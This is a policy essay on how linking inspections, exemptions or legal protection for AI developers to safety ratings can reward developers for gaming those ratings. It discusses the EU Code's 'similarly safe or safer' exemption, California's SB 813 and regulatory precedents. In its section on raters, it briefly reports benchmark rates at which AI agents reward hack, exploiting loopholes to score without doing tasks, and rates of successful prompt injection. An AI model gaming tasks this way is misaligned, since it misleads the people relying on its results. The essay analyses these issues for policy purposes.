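# Perverse incentives when outside oversight of AI developers depends on their safety ratings

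## Safety ratings and the ways oversight can depend on them

The auditors, evaluators and regulators that examine AI developers have limited staff and money, and safety ratings are an obvious guide to where to use them. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors, who can make 120 visits a year in total, and oversees twenty developers. An even split gives each developer six visits. If the regulator instead visits the five top-rated developers three times each, it can visit each of the other fifteen seven times. This seems sensible because inspectors spend more of their time where they expect to find trouble. But it also gives developers a new reason to want a top rating, since any developer that enters the top five, however it got there, goes from seven visits a year to three.

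A safety rating is any grade, score, tier, certificate or formal finding of how safe a developer or its model is. Underlying safety is how safe the developer's models and practices actually are, which the rating is meant to measure. External oversight is examination by parties the developer does not control. These parties can apply scrutiny through inspections, audits, tests and demands for information, which can reveal problems and carry consequences. They can also give support, which is help the developer values, such as free testing, expert advice, funding, legal protection or public endorsement. A free test can be both scrutiny and support, since it helps the developer find flaws and also shows them to an outsider. Oversight is rating-dependent when the amount of scrutiny or support changes with the rating.

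When oversight depends on safety ratings, developers can respond by becoming safer. They can also respond by gaming, which means raising the rating without a matching improvement in safety. A third response is strategic underperformance, which means deliberately scoring lower than they could on capability or safety because the lower score is rewarded.

### Who rates AI developers, and how

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents, press reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute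 averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute cannot check what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also admits that it struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company filled in the institute's questionnaire, which a company can do without making any model safer. It is unclear how much this indicator affected the grades, because the reviewers set their own weights.

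The ratings from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, are narrower. They cover safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will find and limit catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A document scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 100% on one it meets in full, and more for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the G42 framework, which it placed third.

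These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company can score well for having a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything. It can also fail to keep its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Frameworks also change faster than ratings. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that the Future of Life Institute criticizes for retreating on commitments to pause.

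Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, tests the models themselves instead of reviewing paperwork. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on December 1, covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often an AI agent engages in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well on a task without really doing it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

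Gray Swan funds its own public tests and controls the findings, but it also does private evaluations for AI labs. It built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose own models are in the tracker. The results for prompt injection, attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, show no sign of favoritism toward Nvidia. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the model most vulnerable to these attacks, at 94.3%.

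### Different raters, different leaders

Anthropic ranks first on the institute's grades and, by one point, on SaferAI's scores. OpenAI does best on cheating tests, and Google does best on prompt injection, where attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in only 2.3% of cases. The regulator with ten inspectors would therefore send fewer of them to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google depending on which list it used. If it used the prompt injection results, it would inspect Google less, even though Google also makes the model with the highest cheating rate in the published results. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also notes that a model's standing on the tracker can change a good deal with the type of test.

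Raters disagree partly because they count different things. SaferAI ranks Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since Meta's framework is more explicit about how it models risks and Google DeepMind's uses phrases such as "may be updated". Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's 2024 round, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and it complained that the later round left out some of its safety work. The complaint has some merit, because SaferAI's first round also counted research papers and the technical reports that accompany new models, and the later one did not. Part of Meta's rise may therefore reflect the new rules.

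Ratings of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also disputed. The tracker found these models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which uses different tests, rated the two groups about equally safe except on biological risks. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights and came last in the institute's index, told Axios that the index penalizes open developers (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). A regulator that adopts one of these ratings takes a side in this dispute, perhaps unintentionally.

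Dividing scores into tiers causes problems even when there is only one rater. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In the next edition, in July 2026, it scored 2.28 and got a C, because the cutoff for a C+ is 2.3. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators. Any of these changes could move an average by 0.03. A shift that small hardly matters in a newspaper headline, but it would matter a great deal if a C+ meant half as many inspections.

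A regulator that rewards the top-rated developers is rewarding companies that the raters themselves consider well short of adequate. The highest overall grade in the index is a C+, and the highest grade for existential safety, meaning a company's readiness to control far more capable systems, is a D+. The top company in SaferAI's ratings meets about a third of SaferAI's criteria.

### Four ways to tie oversight to a rating

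The three raters rely on reputation to influence companies, since none of them can send inspectors. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure", and Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes for a "race to the top". There are signs that companies care. More than half of those in the latest index answered the questionnaire, up from few at first, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index already affects discussions inside companies, though he is not a neutral source. Stelling and colleagues also expect reputation to push companies toward better practice, but they warn that it may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for show.

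When oversight depends on safety ratings, a good rating brings a developer a more tangible reward in addition to a better reputation. Some AI laws already tie scrutiny to a safety finding. Oversight can depend on ratings in four basic ways.

| Arrangement | Behavior it is meant to reward | Perverse behavior it may reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny falls as the safety rating rises | Making models and practices safer, so as to earn fewer inspections | Gaming the rating; letting practices slip once inspectors seldom come |
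| Scrutiny rises with rated capability | Holding back dangerous capabilities until safeguards are ready | Scoring low on capability tests on purpose |
| Support goes only to developers with high safety ratings | Becoming safer to gain funding, legal protection or endorsement | Gaming the rating; picking the most lenient rater |
| Support goes only to developers with low safety ratings | Admitting weaknesses and using the help to fix them | Scoring low on purpose, or putting off repairs, to keep the help |

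When scrutiny falls as the rating rises, the reward for a high rating is the removal of inspections that could show the rating is false. The other three arrangements don't have this defect. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a game-theory study of AI users and developers, defines trust as reduced monitoring, which fits the regulator with ten inspectors well. When the regulator trusts a developer more, it inspects less often and so learns less about whether the developer deserved that trust.

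A regulator may also increase scrutiny as capability rises, because a more capable developer's mistakes could do more damage even if the developer is careful. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template that an AI evaluation group wrote for developers to adopt, applies the same reasoning, though developers impose the rule on themselves. While a model scores below a general capability threshold, the developer runs only inexpensive tests. Once the model passes the threshold, the developer must carry out more thorough evaluations and adopt specific safeguards. Avoiding these requirements saves money, so developers have an incentive to make a model score below the threshold even if its actual capability is above it.

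Reserving support for high ratings sends help to the developers that may need it least. It also makes a high rating something that raters can sell. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies may prefer to work with outside evaluators whose tests are easier, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. The opposite policy, support for low ratings, sends expert help to the developers with the most to fix, but a developer that fixes its problems then loses the help. How much harm this does depends on how much the support is worth. Few developers would accept a public F in exchange for a few free tests. A large grant, or protection from lawsuits, might make a low rating worth accepting, especially if the rating stayed confidential.

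### What makes the incentive perverse

An incentive is perverse when the easiest way to earn the reward leaves underlying safety unchanged or lowers it. This can happen even when a company is honest. If it changes "may" to "will" throughout its safety framework and intends to keep those commitments, it raises its SaferAI score before changing anything about its models.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can avoid this problem. In their model, an evaluator sees the measurable features that someone's effort improves, but not how they spend that effort. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, while each shortcut raises only one.

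The same reasoning applies to an AI developer whose rating combines a score for its written framework with a score on a behavioral test. Suppose a month of real safety work adds 2 points to each score, a month of polishing the document adds 3 points to the framework score alone, and a month of coaching the model for the test adds 3 points to the test score alone. If the rating counts only the framework score, polishing raises it by 3 points a month and real work raises it by 2. If the rating weights the two scores equally, real work raises it by 2 points a month and either shortcut raises it by 1.5.

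Suppose the shortcuts improve until each adds 5 points a month. Two months of real work still add 4 points to each score, but one month of polishing and one of coaching add 5 to each. No choice of weights can then make the rating favor real work, because the shortcuts beat it on everything the rater can see. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if the person being rated can swap the wanted effort for another mix that produces better scores, no rule that rewards higher scores will bring out the wanted effort. A weighted sum of the scores is enough when no such swap exists. This result is hard to apply to AI developers because nobody has measured how many points a month of polishing or coaching adds.

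Time matters as well. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models a ladder of tiers in which each higher tier brings a larger reward. The score a tester sees is

$$z = x + a^{+} + a^{-}$$

where $x$ is the agent's true quality, $a^{+}$ is effort spent on improving and $a^{-}$ is effort spent on gaming. Both kinds of effort raise the score equally and gaming costs less, but only improvement adds to $x$ and so lasts into the next round. Say a developer is 10 points short of the next tier, with gaming at 1 unit of cost per point and improvement at 3. Gaming costs 10 this year and improvement costs 30. But the developer has to pay for gaming again every year, and by the fourth year it has spent 40. A patient developer would improve, provided the improvement lasts. In AI that is a large proviso, because each new model may bring back problems that the developer had fixed in the old one.

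How close a developer is to a cutoff also affects its choice. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), those just short of a threshold choose manipulation over improvement, even though manipulation may fail, because it takes less effort and they need only a small gain. OpenAI is in a similar position, with a score of 2.28 against a cutoff of 2.3. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has tried to game the index, and crossing the cutoff would currently add only a plus sign to its grade. A regulator that tied inspections to the letter grade would give developers more reason to cross a cutoff, including those just below it, for whom gaming is most worthwhile in this model.

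When a low score is rewarded, gaming the rating is even easier, because doing badly on a test takes little effort. People may also turn down real help to keep a good score. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on a child-welfare tool that counted a family's use of public services, such as food stamps, toward its risk score. Eubanks argued that families might avoid those services for fear of being labeled high-risk. An AI developer would have a similar reason to keep outside testers away if their findings directly affected its rating.

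## Where AI rules already tie scrutiny or support to a safety finding

Few AI rules tie oversight to a safety finding. The clearest example is in the European Union, where a developer can release a new model without independent testing if it shows that the model is about as safe as an earlier one. California considered protecting developers from lawsuits if a private body had certified their models, but the law it passed in September 2026 offers them much less. Most other rules depend on the size of the developer or the model, which a safety rating does not affect.

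### The EU exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, because of their "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

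The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote for the European Commission, makes outside testing the default. Before a company releases a model with systemic risk, the model must be tested by the company's own staff and by qualified evaluators who are independent of the company, financially and otherwise. Appendix 3.5 lets a company go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. During the drafting, the European think tank interface argued for an exception only where a four-week search finds no qualified assessor.

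A developer must apply the "similarly safe or safer" test to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A model could therefore be exempt from outside testing for cyberattacks but still need it for biological weapons.

The developer first picks a reference model. Under Appendix 2.1, the model must meet three conditions:

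1. It was on the market before the Code came out on July 10, 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the assessment must have found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behavior and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for any other model that the developer has all the information to assess fully, including the model's parameters. With less information than that, a rival's model can still serve, but the developer has to justify that it knows enough.
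3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. Appendix 2.2 sets three more conditions:

1. After looking for ways the new model could cause harm, the developer does not foresee any scenario that differs materially from those for the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick standard tests. The developer can ignore a negligible margin of error, and also small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
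3. The developer knows of no difference between the two models, such as weaker safeguards or access to more tools, that could be expected to increase the risk materially. It also has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

The developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

Suppose a company's flagship model has completed the full assessment and scored 70, 55 and 62 on three cyberattack benchmarks. A smaller model from the same family scores 64, 55 and 50. It meets the benchmark condition because none of its scores is higher than the flagship's. If it had scored 58 on the second benchmark, it would not meet the condition unless the company could argue that three extra points are a small gain that adds no material risk. A new flagship that clearly outscores the old one cannot qualify.

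### Who decides, and what the developer gains

The developer makes this judgment itself and must justify it in its Model Report, a safety document sent to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the exemption first. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report does not have to show how the model meets the "similarly safe or safer" conditions, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees the grounds for releasing it without outside tests.

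The exemption saves the developer more than one round of testing:

| Duty | Usual requirement | If the model is "similarly safe or safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model | Not required for that risk |
| Outside testing after release | Evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
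| Updates to the Model Report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies on every risk the developer identified |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

If all of a company's models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

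The developer still has to look for risks, run its own evaluations, send the AI Office a Model Report and report serious incidents. If its model is involved in someone's death, it normally has to report this within 10 days of finding out. A serious incident involving the reference model can also be a reason to update the exempt model's Model Report, because the Code lists incidents involving similar models as an example of such a reason and counts a reference model as similar.

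The exemption has a good reason behind it. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of SaferAI, gave the example of a company that trains three models at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, those two need little extra work. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and they will usually learn more from a new flagship than from the smaller models in its family. The exemption directs them to the flagship because a model clearly more capable than its predecessors cannot qualify.

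### Weak points in the EU exemption

The reference model may never have had an outside test. A model on the market before July 10, 2025 can serve as a reference without going through the Code's assessment, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. A newer one may have gone through the assessment without outside evaluators because the developer could not find any. In both cases, the developer could be comparing two models that only its own staff have tested. The older models will probably matter less over time, since new models soon outscore them.

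It is also unclear whether a developer can use one exempt model as the reference for exempting the next. If so, it could update a model five times, gain two points on a benchmark each time, and call each gain small. The fifth version would then score ten points higher than the last version that outsiders tested. The Code probably rules this out, because a reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2.2 treats exempt models as having skipped parts of it. But the chapter does not explicitly rule it out, and a developer could read it differently.

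The exemption depends heavily on quick benchmarks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Low scores also help a developer meet the benchmark condition, so it could gain by testing its model badly. The other two conditions reduce this risk, because a developer that knows its new model is more dangerous than the reference cannot honestly claim the exemption, whatever the benchmarks show. However, those conditions depend on what the developer knows and foresees, and outside testers are useful partly because they find things the developer did not foresee.

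A reference model can later lose its status, for instance because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. A developer that relied on it for an exemption then has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. If the exempt model's own risks turn out to be unacceptable, the developer must act before proceeding. But if only the reference model's status has changed, the exempt model can stay on the market for those six months without an outside test.

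The public may not learn how often developers use the exemption. Developers explain their use of it to the AI Office in the Model Report, and they can skip the public summary for an exempt model. A researcher who finds no summary cannot tell whether the developer claimed the exemption, decided for some other reason that a summary was unnecessary, or neglected its duties.

Another exemption in the Code depends on capability alone. Signatories normally have to protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little. This fits the arrangement in which scrutiny rises with capability, since the developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

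### What developers gain by signing the Code

Signing the Code brings lighter treatment for the whole company, even if none of its models is exempt. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and that they would benefit from "increased trust". Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they obey the law, and the Commission expects them to explain how, for example by comparing their measures with those in the Code. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models.

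The Commission says this is because it will know less about how these companies work. In its answers to questions about signing, the European Commission (2025) links the extra trust to signatories' openness about their measures. That is a sensible reason to ask other companies more questions, but it has little to do with how safe anyone's models are. Mistral and xAI have signed the safety chapter, though both failed the Future of Life Institute's latest index. Meta got a better grade but is not on the list of signatories, so it may face more questions about safety than either of them.

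A signatory may also get a smaller fine. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, it may give the company credit for carrying out its commitments under the Code. A company with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, so even a modest reduction could save it a lot of money. But the Commission has not promised a reduction or said how large one might be.

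The Commission also offered signatories a year of leniency. If a company did not carry out all its commitments immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it comply. This was a small concession, because the Commission could not enforce these duties against anyone until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to impose fines, and it has said it will enforce full compliance. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

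Signing the Code does not prove that a company obeys the law. Under the AI Act, regulators assume that a company complies if it follows official EU technical standards, unless they find otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). The Code carries no such presumption and is meant to serve only until those standards exist. A signatory can also withdraw at any time.

The link between signing and safety could tighten in practice. If the AI Office checks signatories carefully and concludes that some follow the Code better than others, it might ask the better ones fewer questions, and its conclusions would then work like a safety rating. Staff shortages might encourage this. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters backed a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that staff were constantly working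 to urgent deadlines.

### California's SB 813, from legal shield to one piece of evidence

California's Senate Bill 813 originally offered developers strong protection from lawsuits. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Early versions of the bill called these bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and later ones called them independent verification organizations (IVOs). To certify a model, they would have to find that its developer had taken "heightened care" and followed best practice to prevent injury and property damage.

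The reward for certification shrank as the bill changed. Suppose a certified medical chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and the patient sues the developer for negligence.

- Under the version of March 2025, the certificate was an affirmative defense, meaning that it would defeat the claim once the developer proved it was certified at the time. The patient would lose even with good evidence that the developer had been careless. Only claims of intentional misconduct were excluded.
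- Under a later version, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the patient could overturn this with evidence.
- Under the final law, a court can consider the fact that an audit took place, but it does not decide the case.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticized the original version of the bill as an "immunity shield." The committee argued that the threat of liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and that immunity weakens that reason while leaving injured people to bear their own losses. It also pointed out that the certifiers would audit their own independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could not change a certifier's plan for assessing developers. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

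The counterargument was that certification required heightened care, while ordinary liability law requires only reasonable care, so a developer would have had to do more to earn the protection. The attorney general could also revoke a certifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm, which gave certifiers a reason to be strict. The outcome would have depended on how much certifiers could see, because a certified developer would have had good reason to do whatever the certifier checked but much less reason to take precautions the certifier could not see. The committee voted for the bill 10–0, even though the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which often take opposite sides on liability, both opposed it.

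By January 2026, the bill had become a proposal for a state commission on AI standards, along with IVOs, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the same round of changes removed the legal protection, a presumption of reasonable care. Lawmakers later dropped the commission too and gave its work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). He also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which CIO Dive says creates a state registry of AI auditors.

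The final law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. If a developer has an audit and someone later sues it over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording applies to the fact that an audit took place under one of the state's standards, not to its result. A good audit could help the developer persuade a court that it was careful, while a bad one might help the person suing, especially if the developer ignored the auditor's findings. Because a favorable finding guarantees no reward, the developer has less reason to shop for a lenient auditor than it would have had under the original bill. It still has some reason to, since it can choose and pay the IVO, although the law forbids payment that depends on the result.

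No one has earned any benefit under the law yet. It takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and the agency has until January 1, 2028 to set out how it will approve IVOs. An audit's value will become clear only once courts decide how much weight to give it.

### Rules that go by size instead

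Many duties in AI law apply regardless of any safety finding. In the EU, the amount of computing used to train a model largely determines whether its developer faces the rules on systemic risk. The drafters of the safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. A good safety record does not raise the threshold for a developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, however outsiders rate their safety work.

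Support can also depend on a company's size. Small and medium-sized companies that sign the EU Code can ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations, and they can give less detail in their Model Reports. A small company does not have to score badly to get this help and does not lose it by becoming safer.

A US House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would base developers' duties on computing power, revenue and spending. The White House accord of September 2026 asks every company that signed it to have an outside auditor, so companies with strong and weak safety records have the same reason to hire one. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a developer can avoid outside testing of a model by finding that the model is safe enough.

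A developer cannot reduce its duties under these rules by gaming a safety rating or by becoming safer, so a careful company and a careless one of the same size face the same requirements. Size can also be a poor guide to danger, because a small company with weak safeguards might fall below a threshold that a large, careful one far exceeds.

### How strongly each rule depends on a safety finding

| Rule | What triggers the benefit | Who decides | What the developer gains | Status | Dependence on a safety finding |
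|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models | A comparison with a reference model | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | No outside testing and less reporting | In use under a voluntary code | Strong |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | A safety certificate | A private certifier | A complete defense to many lawsuits | Never became law | Strong |
| Lighter treatment for EU signatories | Signing the Code and following it | The company signs; the AI Office checks | More focused enforcement, and perhaps lower fines | In force | Weak |
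| SB 813, final version | An audit under a state standard | An auditor carries it out; a court weighs it | Evidence that may help in court | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Weak |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | Mainly the computing used in training | Set by law | Fewer duties for models below it | In force | None |

The strong EU link is also narrow, covering one model and usually one risk at a time. The AI Office can still demand information or evaluate the model itself. But the developer makes the safety finding, and outsiders then have less chance to check it. The original SB 813 would have had a certifier make the finding, but the reward would have been much larger, creating more reason to game the result.

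None of these rules uses a published letter grade. The Future of Life Institute's grades and SaferAI's scores can embarrass a company, but they do not change how often the AI Office contacts it or how a California court treats it. For now, a developer that wants less scrutiny under these rules has more to gain from the comparisons it writes for the AI Office, which the public may never see, than from a better public grade.

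## The case for lighter scrutiny of good performers, and its record

Regulators gave good performers lighter scrutiny long before there was an AI industry. In the United States, small banks with good ratings go longer between examinations. In England, top-rated schools were exempt from routine inspection for eight years. The argument for treating AI developers the same way has three premises:

1. There are too few inspectors to examine every developer thoroughly.
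2. Safety ratings track underlying safety, so inspectors will find less wrong at highly rated developers.
3. Developers value lighter scrutiny enough to work for it.

If inspectors are scarce and ratings track safety, a regulator can find more problems by moving inspectors from highly rated developers to low-rated ones. If developers also dislike inspections, this policy gives them a reason to become safer, because a higher rating brings fewer inspections.

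### A worked example

Suppose a regulator oversees twenty developers and can carry out nine inspections a year. An inspection costs an unsafe developer 10, through fines, delays and forced repairs, and costs a safe developer nothing. Becoming safe costs 5.

| Policy | Chance that an unsafe developer faces an inspection | Expected cost of staying unsafe | Cost of becoming safe | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
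| Inspect all developers equally | 0.45 | 4.5 | 5 | Stay unsafe |
| Inspect low-rated developers with probability 0.8 and high-rated ones with probability 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | Become safe |

Tying inspections to ratings takes no extra inspectors here. If ten developers have low ratings and ten have high ones, the regulator makes eight inspections in the low-rated group and one in the high-rated group, for a total of nine, as before. Once all twenty have become safe and earned high ratings, it needs only two inspections. Without ratings, it would need enough staff for eleven inspections, or would have to raise the loss from 10 to 12, to get the same result.

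Low-rated developers change their behavior because they face a higher chance of inspection. The lower chance for high-rated developers mainly frees up inspectors, though it is also a reward if inspections burden safe developers too. If each inspection takes up staff time worth 1, the saving from becoming safe rather than staying unsafe rises from 3 to 3.7.

The policy can fail if too many developers are unsafe at the start. If all twenty have low ratings, nine inspections give each a 0.45 chance of being inspected, as before, instead of 0.8, and all of them stay unsafe. But once three developers have high ratings, the regulator can inspect each of the other seventeen with a probability of about 0.51, which is just enough to make becoming safe cheaper than staying unsafe.

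All of this assumes that only safe developers get high ratings, since an unsafe developer with a high rating would expect to lose only 1.

### Harrington's model of enforcement by past record

The economist Winston Harrington published the classic version of this argument in 1988, in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*. His model offers an explanation for why firms comply with American environmental law a good part of the time even though enforcement is weak. *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the same puzzle, explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violators it finds, and that those it does pursue can expect a penalty well below the cost of complying.

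In Harrington's model, the regulator uses firms' past records to sort them into a good group, which it rarely inspects, and a target group, which it inspects often. If it catches a firm in the good group breaking the rules, it moves that firm to the target group. The firm can return after an inspection finds it obeying the rules. A firm in the good group that breaks the rules therefore risks losing its place there as well as being fined.

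Suppose obeying the rules costs a firm 5 a year and the fine for a violation is 8. Each year the regulator inspects firms in the good group with probability 0.1 and firms in the target group with probability 0.5.

- If the firm always obeys, it pays 5 a year.
- If it never obeys, it ends up in the target group permanently and pays an average of 4 a year in fines.
- If it breaks the rules in the good group and obeys them in the target group, it goes ten years on average before an inspector catches it and it pays the fine of 8. It then obeys for an average of two years, at a cost of 10, until an inspection clears it. That comes to 18 over twelve years, or 1.5 a year.

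Switching is by far the cheapest strategy, so the firm obeys for two years in every twelve, even though obeying always costs more than the expected fine. The regulator makes only two inspections in those twelve years. If it spread them evenly, the expected fine would be about 1.3 a year and the firm would never obey. This extra compliance from the same number of inspections is the "leverage" in Harrington's title.

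However, the firm breaks the rules the whole time it is in the good group. With these numbers, a firm will obey in both groups only if obeying costs it less than 0.8 a year. Most other firms want to be in the good group because they can break the rules there at little risk. This problem doesn't arise in the example with twenty developers, where a developer buys safety once and keeps it. A developer that must pay for safety again with each new model is more like Harrington's firm, and may let its practices slip once it has a high rating.

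The regulator in Harrington's model also inspects a firm before letting it back into the good group. The Future of Life Institute bases its grades largely on documents and questionnaire answers that it cannot check, so a developer could earn a better grade without being inspected.

High compliance despite low fines has other possible explanations. *Regulatory dealing* suggests that the EPA may overlook violations in some places in return for better compliance in others. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that firms are working to stay in a good group.

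### Escalating penalties for air pollution

Stronger evidence comes from the EPA's enforcement of air pollution rules. The EPA imposes high fines on repeat offenders and designates them "high priority violators". *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how plants decide when to invest in equipment that cuts their pollution, and estimates what would happen if the EPA ignored plants' records. If plants paid the same total in fines, the damage from pollution would be 164% higher. To keep the damage at its current level, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519%.

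In an appendix, Blundell and colleagues explain the logic with a simple two-period case. A similar example shows why escalating penalties can work better than a flat fine. Suppose a plant has an even chance of a violation in each of two years. After a violation in the first year, it can pay 4 for equipment that prevents another. With a flat fine of 5, its expected fine in the second year is 2.5, which is less than the price of the equipment, so it does not buy it. If the regulator instead gives a warning for a first violation and charges 10 for a second, the expected fine rises to 5 and the plant buys the equipment. The average number of violations per plant falls from 1 to 0.75, and the regulator never collects a fine.

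Blundell and colleagues also found that both fines and high-priority status are costly to most plants, which supports the premise that firms will work to avoid heavier scrutiny. But the 164% figure comes from a simulation, since the EPA has not ended escalation.

The study also provides more evidence about punishing bad records than about trusting good ones. It does not test whether the EPA could safely stop inspecting plants with clean records. Regulators can identify repeat offenders only by catching their violations, so escalation works only if inspectors keep checking plants in good standing.

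### England's exemption for outstanding schools

In 2012, England's Department for Education exempted primary and secondary schools rated "outstanding", the highest of four grades, from routine inspection. It wanted to reduce the burden on these schools and give them more freedom. The schools inspectorate, Ofsted, could still visit an exempt school if data on exam results or staffing raised concerns, if people complained, or if the school changed significantly. The government ended the exemption in November 2020.

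Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) gives the results from the first full year of new inspections. Inspectors regraded about 370 formerly exempt schools, which had gone more than 13 years on average without an inspection. Only 17% kept the top grade, while 62% dropped to "good" and 21% fell to one of the two lowest grades. Ofsted had reviewed the data on these schools many times without finding enough cause for concern to send inspectors.

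Inspectors also found problems during the exemption. They made 2,900 visits to outstanding schools in those eight years, and 71% ended with the school losing its top grade. Ofsted mostly visited schools it was worried about, so the share would be lower across all exempt schools. Nobody inspected 1,400 schools during the exemption, so they stayed outstanding throughout.

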